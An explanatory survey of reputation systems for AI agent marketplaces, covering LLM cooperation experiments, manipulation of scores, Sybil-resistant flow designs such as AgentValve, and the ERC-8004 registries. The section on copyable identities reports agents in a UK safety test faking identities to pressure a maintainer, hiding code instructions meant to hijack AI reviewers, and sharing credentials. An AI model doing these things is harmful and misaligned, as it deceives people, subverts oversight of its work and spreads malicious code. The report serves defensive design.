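### ALIGN: gossip among self-interested agents

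*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes ALIGN, a system in which agents play the donation game with random partners and no pair meets more than once. After each round, the recipient publishes a message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Every agent can read all the messages but sees only its own encounters directly. Each agent's instructions are to maximise its own long-term reward, with each round's payoff counting 1% less than the one before.

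| Model | Cooperation without gossip | Cooperation with gossip |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning off | 0% | 94% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning on | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |

Zhu and colleagues class the last four as reasoning models and the first four as chat models. None of the reasoning models cooperated without gossip. With gossip, they cooperated when the game had no known end, but mostly defected when they knew which round was the last. Some chat models cooperated in both cases, even though cooperation isn't in an agent's interest when the end is known. More capable reasoners may therefore cooperate more under a well-designed reputation system and less under a badly designed one.

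In their gossip, both kinds of model usually praised cooperators. Reasoning models mostly criticised defectors, while chat models tended to describe the defection in neutral terms. Reputation scores in a marketplace will be too high if its agents leave polite reviews of bad work.

Zhu and colleagues then replaced the messages with a single digit, 0 or 1. Cooperation dropped sharply when the agents weren't told which digit meant "good". It recovered when they were told, but several models still did worse than with full messages. Reinforcement learners had the same difficulty agreeing on what labels mean. Language-model agents can avoid much of this difficulty by using words such as "unreliable", which already have a shared meaning.

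Judging by the published scores, each agent in these runs made only four decisions as a donor. The results show that gossip can establish cooperation quickly, but not that cooperation lasts for hundreds of deals.

### Why CoopEval and RepuNet differ so much

The prisoner's dilemma results of 41% and 93% are comparable in what they measure, because at CoopEval's payoffs the rescaled average payoff equals the share of cooperative moves. The temptation to cheat doesn't explain the gap. An agent that cheated a cooperator got 5 points instead of 3 in RepuNet and 3 instead of 2 in CoopEval, so cheating was, if anything, more attractive in RepuNet.

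Ren and colleagues report results from the last five rounds, while CoopEval weights early rounds more heavily, so about half of its result comes from the first three. This difference would matter if cooperation in CoopEval rose as histories built up, but a large late rise is unlikely because agents treated partners with good histories worse than partners with none.

ALIGN helps to narrow down the other explanations, because it shares some features with each of the two experiments.

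| | CoopEval | RepuNet | ALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents run on | six models, mixed | one model at a time | one model at a time |
| Partners | random | increasingly chosen by the agents | random |
| Instructions | maximise own points | half selfish, half altruistic | maximise own long-term reward |
| Information about partners | raw past moves | written opinions and scores | public messages |

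RepuNet's agents could drop bad partners, while CoopEval's had to play whomever they met. Experiments with people suggest that choosing partners should help cooperators. But agents can cooperate at high rates without that choice. GPT-4o mini, the model in RepuNet's main runs, reached 99% cooperation in ALIGN with random partners. Partner choice also isn't enough by itself, since cooperation in RepuNet fell to 9% when agents could still form links but had no reputations or gossip. Ren and colleagues did not test reputations with random partners throughout, so it is unknown how much of RepuNet's 93% cooperation rate depends on partner choice.

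RepuNet instructed ten of its twenty agents to be altruistic and the other ten to put themselves first. The same characters took part in the runs that collapsed, so altruistic instructions alone can't sustain cooperation. They may still have helped reputations sustain it, much as a minority of fixed cooperators did for reinforcement learners. RepuNet's prompts also told agents to judge each other's "pro-sociality", which gave them all the same idea of good conduct from the start. ALIGN shows that cooperation can emerge without altruistic characters, but not whether RepuNet would work without them.

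CoopEval's instructions to maximise points may explain why nearly all the newer models defected when they had no information about their partners. Yet ALIGN's agents also had selfish goals, and most of them cooperated once they could gossip. Agents with selfish instructions can therefore still cooperate, but whether they do depends on whether they expect to benefit from a good reputation.

CoopEval tested newer models than the other two studies did. Ren and colleagues repeated their prisoner's dilemma with Qwen3 plus and Gemini 2.5 Flash and got 95% cooperation with both, so the result doesn't depend on GPT-4o mini. But they didn't test GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3.

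De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, compared older and newer language models. They told models that a partner was cooperative, competitive or of unknown character, then had them play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a scripted partner. Both older and newer models cooperated more with partners labelled cooperative. The newer models (Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2) cooperated 62% of the time with these partners and 42% of the time with those labelled competitive. They responded much more strongly to what the partner actually did, cooperating 91% of the time with a generous strategy and 18% with an exploitative one.

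Newer models can therefore use a reputation when it is stated plainly, so model generation alone is unlikely to explain CoopEval's low figures. However, the comparison between generations is confounded, because the models differ in training and size as well as in reasoning, and de Melo and colleagues asked only the newer ones to explain every decision in the main runs.

The evidence shows that high cooperation requires neither partner choice nor altruistic characters, and that selfish instructions don't prevent it. It can't show how much each of these factors contributed to the gap. Two other differences may matter more. CoopEval mixed six models that could interpret the same history differently, while the other experiments used copies of one model that probably interpreted it similarly. CoopEval's agents also saw only raw moves, without judgments of them, so each agent had to work out whether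 a past defection was cheating or justified punishment.

An experiment could test these explanations by changing one thing at a time in CoopEval: giving all agents the same model, adding a written verdict to each history, or letting agents refuse a partner. The test of written verdicts would be the most useful to marketplace operators, since they can add verdicts to a registry but can't control which models their customers use.

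### Knowing whom to trust is not the same as acting on it

Even an accurate score may not change what an agent does. In negotiation experiments by Sarker and colleagues, agents identified a secret saboteur within a few games. Every game had at least one deal that all four honest parties could accept, and a deal needed only four of the five votes to pass, so the honest agents could have ignored the saboteur.

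When agents received trust scores with no advice on how to use them, they did not reach agreement significantly more often than agents without scores. Sarker and colleagues then added instructions on how to take trust into account when proposing and voting. The table shows the results for Grok 4.1 Fast in games where one of the honest parties bargained hard. Without any scores, 45.5% of these games ended in agreement.

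| Method of scoring | Scores only | Same scores, with guidance | Guidance from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta score | 35.5% | 66.0% | 68.5% |
| Rubric | 37.0% | 65.0% | 58.0% |
| Free judgment | 45.0% | 61.5% | 68.5% |

The middle column is the most informative because its agents received the same scores that agents in the first column had formed. Guidance alone raised agreement by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points. When the scores were also formed under guidance, agreement did not clearly change further.

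The guidance might have worked by encouraging agents to compromise, so Sarker and colleagues also tested the guidance with uninformative scores. Agreement was 49.0% when every score was fixed at 0.5 and 55.5% when the scores were random. Neither was a statistically significant improvement on having no scores. Most of the gain therefore seems to require both accurate scores and instructions for using them.

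The agents' private reasoning shows how deals fell through. Some honest agents trusted the proposer but voted no to hold out for better terms, which, combined with the saboteur's vote, was enough to defeat a deal that everyone else could accept. Others expected a party they distrusted to vote no, concluded that the deal would fail anyway, and voted against it too. In one case the distrusted party voted yes, and the deal failed because the agent that had expected it to fail voted no.

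Gemini 2.5 Flash gained almost nothing from being told how to use its scores, even when those scores were more accurate than Grok's. Grok's gains were smaller in the harder games, which had two hard bargainers, and most were too uncertain to distinguish from chance. Owners should therefore test whether their agent's decisions change when a score changes. For simple purchases, they can avoid the problem by applying a score threshold in ordinary code and leaving the rest of the deal to the model.

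### When conduct changes with the context

A language-model agent can also behave very differently from its record when its situation changes. In de Melo and colleagues' experiment, the models knew that the game would last 20 rounds. In the last round with a generous partner, Claude 4.6 always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation, and otherwise its choice depended partly on the partner's facial expressions, shown as pictures. A customer relying on a record of good conduct in earlier rounds would not have predicted GPT-5.2's final defection, so buyers have a reason not to announce which job will be the last.

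Agents' behavior also depends on whether they have something at stake. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, divided agents into two groups with meaningless names and asked them to share out ten points between a member of each group. When the agents could keep nothing for themselves, many gave most of the points to their own group based only on its name. This bias shrank when they could keep points, falling from 9.6 points to 2.3 for GPT-5.6 Terra. A record from tasks where an agent has nothing at stake can therefore be a poor guide to how it will behave when it does.

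The agents' behaviour depended more on what they had seen others do. After ten rounds in which members of each group favoured one another, most models strongly favoured their own group, even when they lost points by doing so. They also favoured strangers with the same group name. When they saw a history in which everyone shared equally, this bias almost disappeared. If an agent moved from a fair marketplace to a partisan one, its behaviour could therefore change while its reputation score stayed the same.

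GPT-6 Astra is the clearest example of an agent whose record was accurate for the conditions that produced it but did not predict its behaviour in others. It split the points equally in 590 of 592 decisions made after real interactions between agents, but responded strongly when Chen gave it a scripted history in which the groups were polarised.

Chen also made agents choose between a stingy member of their own group and a generous member of the other, to test what they do when an individual's record conflicts with its group. Eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models favoured the generous outsider, while the four smallest favoured their own group. More capable models thus seem better at using individual reputations, which is encouraging for systems that publish them. But how a system presents a record can matter as much as its content. When Chen rewrote the prompts in plain prose, GPT-4.1 mini's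 response to the group's history fell from 3.8 points to about zero.

Operators can partly address this by recording the conditions of each job with its result, such as the price, whether the customer could check the work, and whether more work was likely to follow. The importer's agent could then look for translations done under conditions like its own. As with separate scores for separate tasks, each added condition leaves fewer jobs to compare, so it makes sense to start with the conditions that change the agents' conduct most.

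## How can scores be manipulated, and which defences work?

Records of each job's conditions help only if they are accurate, and an agent that profits from a good score has a reason to falsify them. *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Friedman, Resnick and Sami, 2011) considers three threats: dishonest feedback, false identities and whitewashing, which means dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. An agent can also build a good record by doing small jobs honestly, then cheat on a large one.

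| Manipulation | Example | Step it exploits |
|---|---|---|
| False praise or blame | A competitor reports good translations as bad | Recording outcomes |
| Collusion | Two sellers confirm and praise jobs that neither did | Recording outcomes, when the operator relies on both sides to confirm a job |
| Sybil attack | One owner rates its own agent from fifty accounts | Combining ratings, when each account counts as a separate customer |
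| Whitewashing | A seller with a bad record registers again | Making the score available, because buyers can't find the old record |
| Building up a record | A seller does twenty small jobs well, then keeps a large payment | Using the score in a decision |

A small number of false ratings can lower an agent's score substantially. An agent with 90 good jobs and 10 bad ones has a Beta score of 0.89, and 50 false complaints reduce it to 0.60.

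A seller can exploit its score without false ratings by building up a record on small jobs before seeking a large one. Suppose it does twenty jobs at 5 each and then asks the importer for 1,000 in advance. Its Beta score is 0.95. If the importer's agent instead weights each past job by its value relative to the new one, the twenty jobs together count as only a tenth of a job, and the score is 0.52. The drawback is that an honest seller also has to work its way up through medium-sized jobs, or put down a deposit, before it can win a large one.

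### Checking and limiting ratings

The simplest defence against invented jobs is to accept a rating only with proof that the rater paid for the job. A competitor then has to buy a translation before it can give one a bad rating. Proof of payment is a weaker defence against false praise, because an owner that pays its own agent gets the money back. If the marketplace keeps 5% of each payment, eighteen fake jobs at 40 each cost the owner 36 and raise a newcomer's score from 0.5 to 0.95.

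Proof of payment doesn't show that a rating is honest either. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose in *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* that agents sign every record they submit. They acknowledge that a signature can't guarantee a record is true, although it identifies the agent responsible for it.

An operator can also limit each rater's influence, for instance by counting all of a customer's ratings as one. Fifty complaints from a competitor then do no more harm than one, but the system also discards most of what a loyal customer has learned from fifty real jobs. The limit also gives attackers a reason to open more accounts.

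Using the median rating instead of the mean protects a score from false ratings as long as most ratings are honest. If nine customers rate a translator at 0.9 and a competitor adds four ratings of 0, the mean drops to 0.62, while the median stays at 0.9. With ten false ratings, however, the median drops to 0. A median can also hide honest warnings. If six of ten customers received perfect translations and four received useless ones, the median rating is perfect, which would be dangerous for a buyer who needs safety manuals translated.

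### Paying for truthful reports

Some operators might prefer to pay raters for honesty, but they usually can't observe whether a job was good. Rewarding raters for agreeing with each other doesn't work. Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, gives an example that fits the translation market. Half the translators are good and half are poor. Customers are satisfied with 85% of a good translator's jobs and 45% of a poor one's. A customer that receives bad work will suspect that the translator is poor, but by Bayes' rule it should still expect a 0.54 probability that the next customer will be satisfied. If the operator pays for agreement, the dissatisfied customer does best to report "good".

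Peer prediction avoids this by treating each report as a forecast of another customer's report. A report of "good" implies a 0.71 probability that the other customer will also report "good", and a report of "bad" implies 0.54. The operator pays the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what the other customer actually reported:

| | Other customer reports "good" | Other customer reports "bad" |
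|---|---|---|
| **Rater reports "good"** | −0.34 | −1.24 |
| **Rater reports "bad"** | −0.62 | −0.77 |

A dissatisfied customer now expects a payment of −0.69 if it tells the truth and −0.76 if it lies. A satisfied customer also does better by telling the truth, as long as others are truthful. The operator can add a constant to every payment to make them all positive.

The incentive is small compared with the size of the payments. To outweigh a bribe of 10 for a false "good", the operator would have to multiply the payments by about 145, and a rater's income from one report could then vary by 130 depending on what a stranger said. A more serious problem is that raters earn more if they all report "good" regardless of quality: −0.34 each, compared with an average of −0.63 when everyone is truthful. Loiseau considers this outcome less likely than truthful reporting. It may be more likely among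 agents that run on the same model, since they could settle on the same habit without communicating.

### Cheap pseudonyms

Even honest ratings don't deter a seller from cheating if it can discard its record. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999) models this with a large population of players who are paired at random to play a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the other gets −1. After every round, newcomers replace a fixed share of the players. Everyone can look up the full history of any identity.

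If players can't change identities, almost full cooperation is stable when players cooperate with everyone except those who broke this rule in the previous round. If new identities are free, a player can cheat, return as a newcomer and cheat again, for a payoff of 2 per round instead of 1.

Players can deter others from cheating and then starting again as newcomers by making newcomers "pay their dues". When a newcomer meets an established player, the newcomer cooperates and the established player sometimes cheats it. If 10% of players leave each round, established players have to cheat newcomers about 58% of the time. A player that cheats an established partner gains 1, but it has a 0.9 probability of still being in the game next round, when it would lose about 1.11 by starting again. On average, the loss cancels the gain, so the player has nothing to gain by cheating.

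Honest newcomers owe the same dues as returning cheats because nobody can tell them apart. They later recover about half by collecting dues from others, and the average payoff is 0.95 per round instead of 1. The loss grows with turnover, and the average payoff is 0.89 if 20% of players leave each round.

Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement achieves significantly more cooperation in a large population whose members occasionally make mistakes. Any such arrangement must make an established identity valuable enough, compared with a new one, to deter cheating. The least wasteful way is to transfer value from newcomers to established players, because the established players gain part of what the newcomers lose. Distrusting newcomers only in rounds that follow an act of cheating would make little difference. If 1,000 players each make a mistake 1% of the time, only 0.004%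 of rounds are free of mistakes, so newcomers would be distrusted almost permanently.

By the same reasoning, a newcomer should charge less instead of starting with small jobs, because a discount benefits the customer while limiting job size benefits nobody. However, the model covers only the temptation to cheat. A small first job also tests skill, which may justify the limit.

### Fees, deposits and single identities

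An entry fee makes newcomers pay their dues in money. Nobody has to judge players' conduct, but a fee high enough to deter rich cheats can exclude poor newcomers. In Friedman and Resnick's example, players stay for ten rounds on average and earn at most 1 per round by cooperating, so an ordinary player would pay no more than 10 to enter. For a wealthy player who values money a hundredth as much, the fee would have to be about 111 to outweigh the gain from cheating once.

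A deposit costs honest sellers less, because they get it back. But it carries a risk of false complaints, and it has to be large if the operator misses some cheating. If cheating gains a seller 40 and the operator catches half of all cases, the deposit must exceed 80 to deter it.

A party can also split its deposit across several identities, then use some in an attack and keep the others out of it, or attack with several at once. In *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks*, Chitra, Penna and Schneider study blockchain systems that confiscate participants' deposits for misconduct, and prove that no penalty rule can prevent both strategies.

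Limiting each person to one identity removes the need for dues. Friedman and Resnick propose an intermediary that issues each person a single pseudonym per marketplace. The person proves who they are, and the intermediary checks that it hasn't issued them a pseudonym before. It then signs the new pseudonym cryptographically without seeing it, much like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. Players can distrust anyone without such a pseudonym, and almost full cooperation is stable again.

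This preserves privacy but depends on reliable identity checks, and a cheat can still borrow other people's identities. Ford and Strauss suggest issuing pseudonyms at in-person events, which makes borrowing an identity less useful but would be inconvenient for a worldwide market.

### Why false identities defeat many global scores

If a marketplace doesn't limit identities, its choice of scoring formula matters. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, prove that no symmetric reputation function can resist false identities, except a useless one that gives everyone the same score. A function is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of ratings, so two agents who swap names also swap scores.

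An attacker can use false identities to manipulate a symmetric reputation function, which scores agents only by the pattern of ratings. Suppose a market has 100 agents and the attacker has the lowest score. It creates 100 false identities and copies every rating in the market among them, so each real agent has a fake double with the same pattern of ratings. The function has to give the best agent's double the same score as the best agent. The attacker now controls an identity tied for first place without having served any customers.

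Loiseau presents a stronger version, which states that no symmetric function can protect its ranking in every network, even if the attacker can add only one identity. The theorem covers PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages. It also covers the net count, the mean and the Beta score if every account's ratings count equally. Requiring proof of payment can make the attack more expensive, but the formula itself offers no protection.

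### Scores measured from a trusted starting point

A scoring function that resists false identities has to treat some agents differently from others. One way is to measure trust outward from the truster. Each link in the network has a capacity, the amount one agent would trust another with. A trustee's score is the maximum flow, the largest total that can pass from the truster to the trustee without exceeding any link's capacity.

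Suppose the importer's agent knows two other buying agents, A and B, and both know a translator, T:

| Link | Capacity |
|---|---|
| Importer → A | 8 |
| Importer → B | 5 |
| A → T | 4 |
| B → T | 3 |

At most 4 units of trust can reach T through A and 3 through B, so T's score is 7. T now creates 1,000 false identities that trust T and each other with a million units each. Nobody else trusts them, so every path from the importer to a false identity must pass through A → T or B → T. Those two links still have a total capacity of 7, so no false identity can score more than 7. T can get a higher score only if a real agent trusts it more.

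Measuring reputation from the truster's position doesn't prevent manipulation unless the formula is also suitable. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on a version of PageRank that measures reputation from a chosen agent. The attacker creates one false identity and links it to its own identity in both directions with very large weights, which attracts more work than the attacker has earned.

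Maximum flow is also vulnerable, because each of T's false identities can score 7. If the importer gave every one of them a job worth 7, it could lose 7,000. Stannat and colleagues therefore judge an attack by the total score of all the attacker's identities. *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009) describes SumUp, a voting system that avoids the problem by making votes share the capacity of the links they pass through. An attacker can cast no more false votes than it has links from honest users, however many identities it creates.

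An agent can also improve its rank by lowering another agent's score. In the example, B scores 5 and T scores 7. If B stops vouching for T, T's score falls to 4 and B overtakes it. Stannat and colleagues describe maximum flow as protecting rankings, but this example supports Loiseau's claim that it protects only the size of scores. Using the flow to limit how much to risk is therefore safer than using it to rank sellers.

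Flow-based scores are also harder on newcomers, because an agent that nobody vouches for scores 0.

### AgentValve

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) applies flow limits to payments between AI agents, partly in response to the manipulation that researchers measured in registries built on ERC-8004. Its smart contract allows a payment only if there is enough unused capacity between buyer and seller, then reserves that capacity so that no other payment can use it.

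Suppose the importer pays T 7 in the earlier example. The contract reserves 4 on each link of the route through A and 3 on each link of the route through B. T's false identities can't receive anything while the reservation lasts. What happens next depends on the importer's feedback:

| Feedback | Effect on capacity |
|---|---|
| Good | The contract releases the reserved capacity and adds 7 to a direct link from the importer to T |
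| Neutral, or none before the deadline | The contract releases the reserved capacity |
| Bad | The contract permanently removes the reserved capacity from every link on the route |

At any moment, attackers can cheat honest agents out of no more than the total capacity of the links from honest agents to attackers. If two such links have a capacity of 10 each, the limit is 20, even if the attackers' identities trust each other with 1,000.

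The design also addresses whitewashing and records built on small jobs. A new seller can pay a non-refundable fee to receive equal capacity from a pre-trusted agent, so an attacker must spend 20 for the chance to steal 20. Twenty successful jobs at 5 each earn a seller 100 of new capacity, far too little for a payment of 1,000.

Malicious buyers can use false complaints to destroy capacity between honest agents. They first have to earn capacity by paying honest sellers and giving good feedback. For each unit they pay, they can destroy at most H − 1 units of honest capacity, where H is the largest number of links in a route.

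Zhang and colleagues tested the system on a network of 1,055 agents and 1,628 links, built from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026. When they added 10,000 false identities, possible losses stayed at the limit. A system that based payment limits on the number of positive ratings would have allowed losses 10,000 times as large. The result follows directly from the design, so it confirms that the software works but doesn't show how much real agents would choose to trust each other.

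The more informative tests measured how many honest payments the system would allow. On the Ethereum network, each payment was worth at most about $12. The researchers also generated a denser network of 8,192 agents with six outgoing links each.

| Most links per route | Most paths per payment | Allowed, Ethereum network | Allowed, denser network | Most honest capacity destroyed per unit paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
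| 2 | 1 | 13% | 0% | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 41% | 85% | 5 |
| 10 | 8 | 50% | 100% | 9 |

Longer routes let more honest payments through, but they also let malicious buyers destroy more capacity. On the Ethereum network, 44% of payments were impossible under any route limits because there wasn't enough trust between the two parties. A young market would therefore have to reject a large share of honest business or start with more capacity from pre-trusted agents. Processing a payment along a single link cost about $0.04–$0.21, roughly three times the fee for an ordinary token transfer.

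AgentValve limits possible losses at any one time, but not over a longer period. If the importer discovers a translation error after the feedback deadline, the contract will already have released the capacity, and the seller can cheat again. A later deadline gives buyers more time to find errors but ties up capacity for longer. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a malicious buyer could repeatedly reserve capacity and let the deadline pass, which would block honest payments without destroying any trust.

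### Identities that agents can copy, share and sell

AI agents make several of these attacks easier. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, reports that agents in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute created fake online identities to pressure a software maintainer into approving malicious code. Traupman describes websites that deter mass registration with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out. An agent marketplace can't use this defence because its honest participants are programs too.

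Agents that review work may also be manipulated through the work itself. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that, in the same test, an agent hid instructions in its code that were meant to hijack any AI assistant reviewing it. A translator could similarly deliver a manual containing a hidden instruction to give a top rating. Proof of payment wouldn't help, because the job and the customer would both be real. The buying agent's owner could reduce the risk by having a separate program check the work and supply the rating.

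One owner can run a hundred copies of an agent under different names. If those copies rate a seller, they may look like a hundred independent raters, which defeats medians and filters that rely on an honest majority. Limiting each agent to one identity does little to prevent this, because agents are easy to copy, so the reputation system's operator has to limit each owner to one identity instead. The operator can still score an owner's agents separately, as long as a penalty for one also applies to the others. Honest owners lose some privacy this way, and a firm with many agents could suffer for one agent's fault.

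Conversely, several agents sometimes act under one name. iTnews reports that an agent in the institute's test deliberately exposed its account credentials so that other agents could use the account. Certificates like those Hu and colleagues propose would not prevent this. They show that whoever signed a record holds the right cryptographic key, but not which program is using the key, and an owner can replace the model behind the key as easily as update it.

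Owners can also sell an identity together with its record. Friedman and Resnick mention a model by Tadelis in which names pass from more skilled to less skilled owners, making reputations less informative but not worthless. The danger is greater if the buyer intends to cheat. Suppose a good record would earn an honest owner an extra 2 per job over the next hundred jobs, or 200 in total. A cheat that could collect 300 in advance payments before the first complaint would outbid every honest buyer.

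An operator could require owners to declare when they sell an identity and then discount its old record, but it can't detect an undeclared transfer of the private key. Capping the payments an identity can hold for unfinished work at 150 makes its record worth more to an honest buyer than to a dishonest one. This cap works whether or not the operator knows about the sale, but it also restricts honest agents that could have handled more work at once.

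## What has happened where reputation scores were put into use?

Buyers on eBay were paying strangers in advance long before software agents did. In *The Value of Reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) measured the value of a good record there through an experiment with an established seller of vintage postcards. He sold matching lots under his usual name, which had a long record of good feedback, and under new names. Buyers were willing to pay about 8% more for lots under the established name. In a second test, one or two negative ratings on a new name made no measurable difference to what buyers would pay.

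An 8% premium is a fairly weak deterrent to cheating. If a seller gained the full price of one lot by cheating and then had to start again under a new name, it would take about twelve sales without the premium to cancel out the gain.

Ratings were also too positive. Buyers and sellers on eBay originally rated each other in public, so a buyer who complained risked a complaint in return, and many unhappy buyers left no rating. In 2007 eBay added anonymous ratings of details such as delivery time, and in 2008 it stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings. Even so, *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) found that the median seller had 100% positive feedback. The paper proposed dividing a seller's positive ratings by all of their transactions instead of only the rated ones, so that unrated transactions lower the score. To prevent retaliation, Airbnb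 has since 2014 hidden each party's review until both have written one or the deadline has passed.

Software agents can avoid some of these problems. A buying agent can rate every job with almost no effort and apply the same threshold to every seller, including new ones. But a seller that can see who wrote each rating can still refuse to serve agents that criticised it. And a registry can count unrated jobs only if it knows how many jobs a seller has done.

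### What ERC-8004 records

The largest test of reputation scores for autonomous agents so far is ERC-8004, a draft Ethereum standard for public agent registries on blockchains. The first draft dates from August 2025, and the registries went live on 29 January 2026. Anyone can register or rate an agent without an operator's permission.

The standard defines three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number and can link it to a registration file, which describes the agent and lists the addresses where others can reach it. Each entry is a transferable token, so its owner can sell it. The reputation registry stores feedback from clients. The validation registry is meant for independent checks, for instance by validators that put down a deposit and run the job again, but *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no validation registry in use on the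 main networks by May 2026.

QuickNode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026) lists the fields of a feedback record. To rate a translation 87.5 out of 100, the importer's agent would submit the value 875 and specify one decimal place. It could add two tags, such as "quality" and "Finnish", and a link to a file with evidence, such as a payment record. It could later revoke the rating, but the record would stay visible. The only restriction the contract enforces on who may rate an agent is that its owner and authorised operators can't.

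Each reader of the registry chooses which reviewers and tags to include, and the contract returns the mean of the matching records. An agent therefore has no single official score, and two buying agents can get different scores for the same seller.

An earlier draft from Ethereum limited scores to between 0 and 100 and required an agent to authorise each client before that client could rate it. The deployed contract has neither rule. Authorisation would have kept strangers from posting false complaints, but it would not have stopped an agent's owner from authorising fake clients.

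### Who registered

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and feedback record on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
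| Feedback without evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no feedback after its removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Only about 12,000 of the 173,473 registered agents had a valid file declaring a service that others could try to use. The paper's abstract calls these services live, but the count includes every declared service, whether or not it works. On Ethereum, 53% of agents had no link to a file. On BNB Smart Chain, most had a valid file, but owners had copied much of the text. One description of a trading agent appeared in 49,187 registrations, almost all on that chain.

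On Ethereum, the top 1% of wallets held 58.5% of agents, but the agents in one wallet may be run by different parties, because some platforms register agents for their users. An account associated with the platform Nookplot, for example, received 6,975 identities on Base and passed on 6,909 of them.

Two other studies of Ethereum found much the same. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) examined the first 10,000 agents, which owners registered in under eight hours. Of these, 2,144 linked to a file, and only 72 of the links led to readable information. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* (OB-David) classed about 95% of roughly 34,000 agents as inactive in June. Most agent services run outside the blockchain, so some of these agents may have been working without leaving a record there.

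Registrations have grown quickly since then. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin and Chen, 2026) analysed 386,665 identities, and Zhang and colleagues put the total at over 550,000 by October. These counts may cover more blockchains than the May figures. They also don't measure feedback quality, so the May data remain the best guide to whether the feedback is reliable.

### Four conditions for a trustworthy score

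The registry, as deployed, met none of the four conditions that Xiong and colleagues require before a buyer can rely on a mean score.

The records behind a reputation score must measure the same thing on the same scale. ERC-8004 lets reviewers record almost any number, including ratings, response times and revenue in dollars. Averaging a rating of 90 with revenue of $1,600 gives 845, which is meaningless. Selecting a single tag doesn't always help, because reviewers on Ethereum used the tag "review" for both five-point and hundred-point ratings, so a 4 could be very good or terrible.

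The second condition is that a few hostile reviewers must not be able to move the score at will. The contract accepts values up to 10³⁸ in either direction, so one reviewer can set any agent's mean score to any value. The most-rated agent had 1,552 records with a mean of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would lower its mean to 0.

Limiting ratings to the range from 0 to 100 would stop this attack but not a slower one. Suppose an agent has n ratings with a mean of m, and someone adds k ratings at the maximum, M. The new mean is (nm + kM)/(n + k). It reaches a threshold τ when:

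k ≥ n(τ − m) / (M − τ)

If a translator has 20 ratings that average 80 out of 100 and buyers require an average of 90, its owner needs 20 more top ratings to reach that threshold. If it has four ratings that average 85, the owner needs two. The average rated agent on Base had 4.3 ratings. For tags that seemed to use a hundred-point scale, the median agent on each chain needed one top rating to reach 90, and 68–88% of agents needed five or fewer.

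Lowering a score is easier still. It takes ten more top ratings to raise the average of 20 ratings from 85 to 90, but two zeros are enough to lower it from 95 to below 90. A higher threshold increases this advantage for a competitor that wants to do harm.

The third condition is that feedback must come from real dealings. Nearly all the records contained neither a claimed payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent the type of payment used by x402, a protocol that lets agents pay for web services one request at a time. Reviewers there also rated 11,800 agents that had no link to a registration file, so it is hard to see how a customer could have found and hired them through the registry.

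The fourth condition is that manipulating a score must cost more than it can earn. The median cost of one feedback record was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. Among the Base agents whose payments Xiong and colleagues could identify, the median agent had received $0.70, or 259 times the median cost of a feedback record there. An agent's past income doesn't measure what an attacker could gain by changing its score, but with feedback this cheap, even a tiny gain would be enough to make manipulation profitable.

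### How the study found coordinated reviewers

A new wallet usually needs money for transaction fees before it can post a rating. Xiong and colleagues traced which wallet first funded each reviewer, and flagged reviewers whose funding led back to the same source. If A funded B and B funded C, then B and C belong to the same group.

Some of the groups behaved much like automated campaigns. One operator on Base funded 80 wallets, and each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100. All but one of the wallets then became inactive. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 linked reviewers wrote 21,863 records covering only 312 agents.

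A shared source of funds doesn't prove fraud. Customers of the same exchange, or users of a platform that pays their first fees, can share a funder without knowing each other. The method also misses an attacker who funds each wallet from a different source. The true share of coordinated reviewers could be higher or lower than the flagged share.

The payment records on Base show that the flags are hard to interpret. Of the 770 records that claimed a payment, 713 came from flagged reviewers, almost the same proportion as among records without evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a claimed payment does not indicate whether feedback is genuine, because nobody checks the claim. Yet 669 of the 770 contain a code that leads to an actual payment, so at least 612 flagged records were linked to real payments. Either coordinated reviewers were paying real money, perhaps to their own agents,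 or the method flagged some honest customers.

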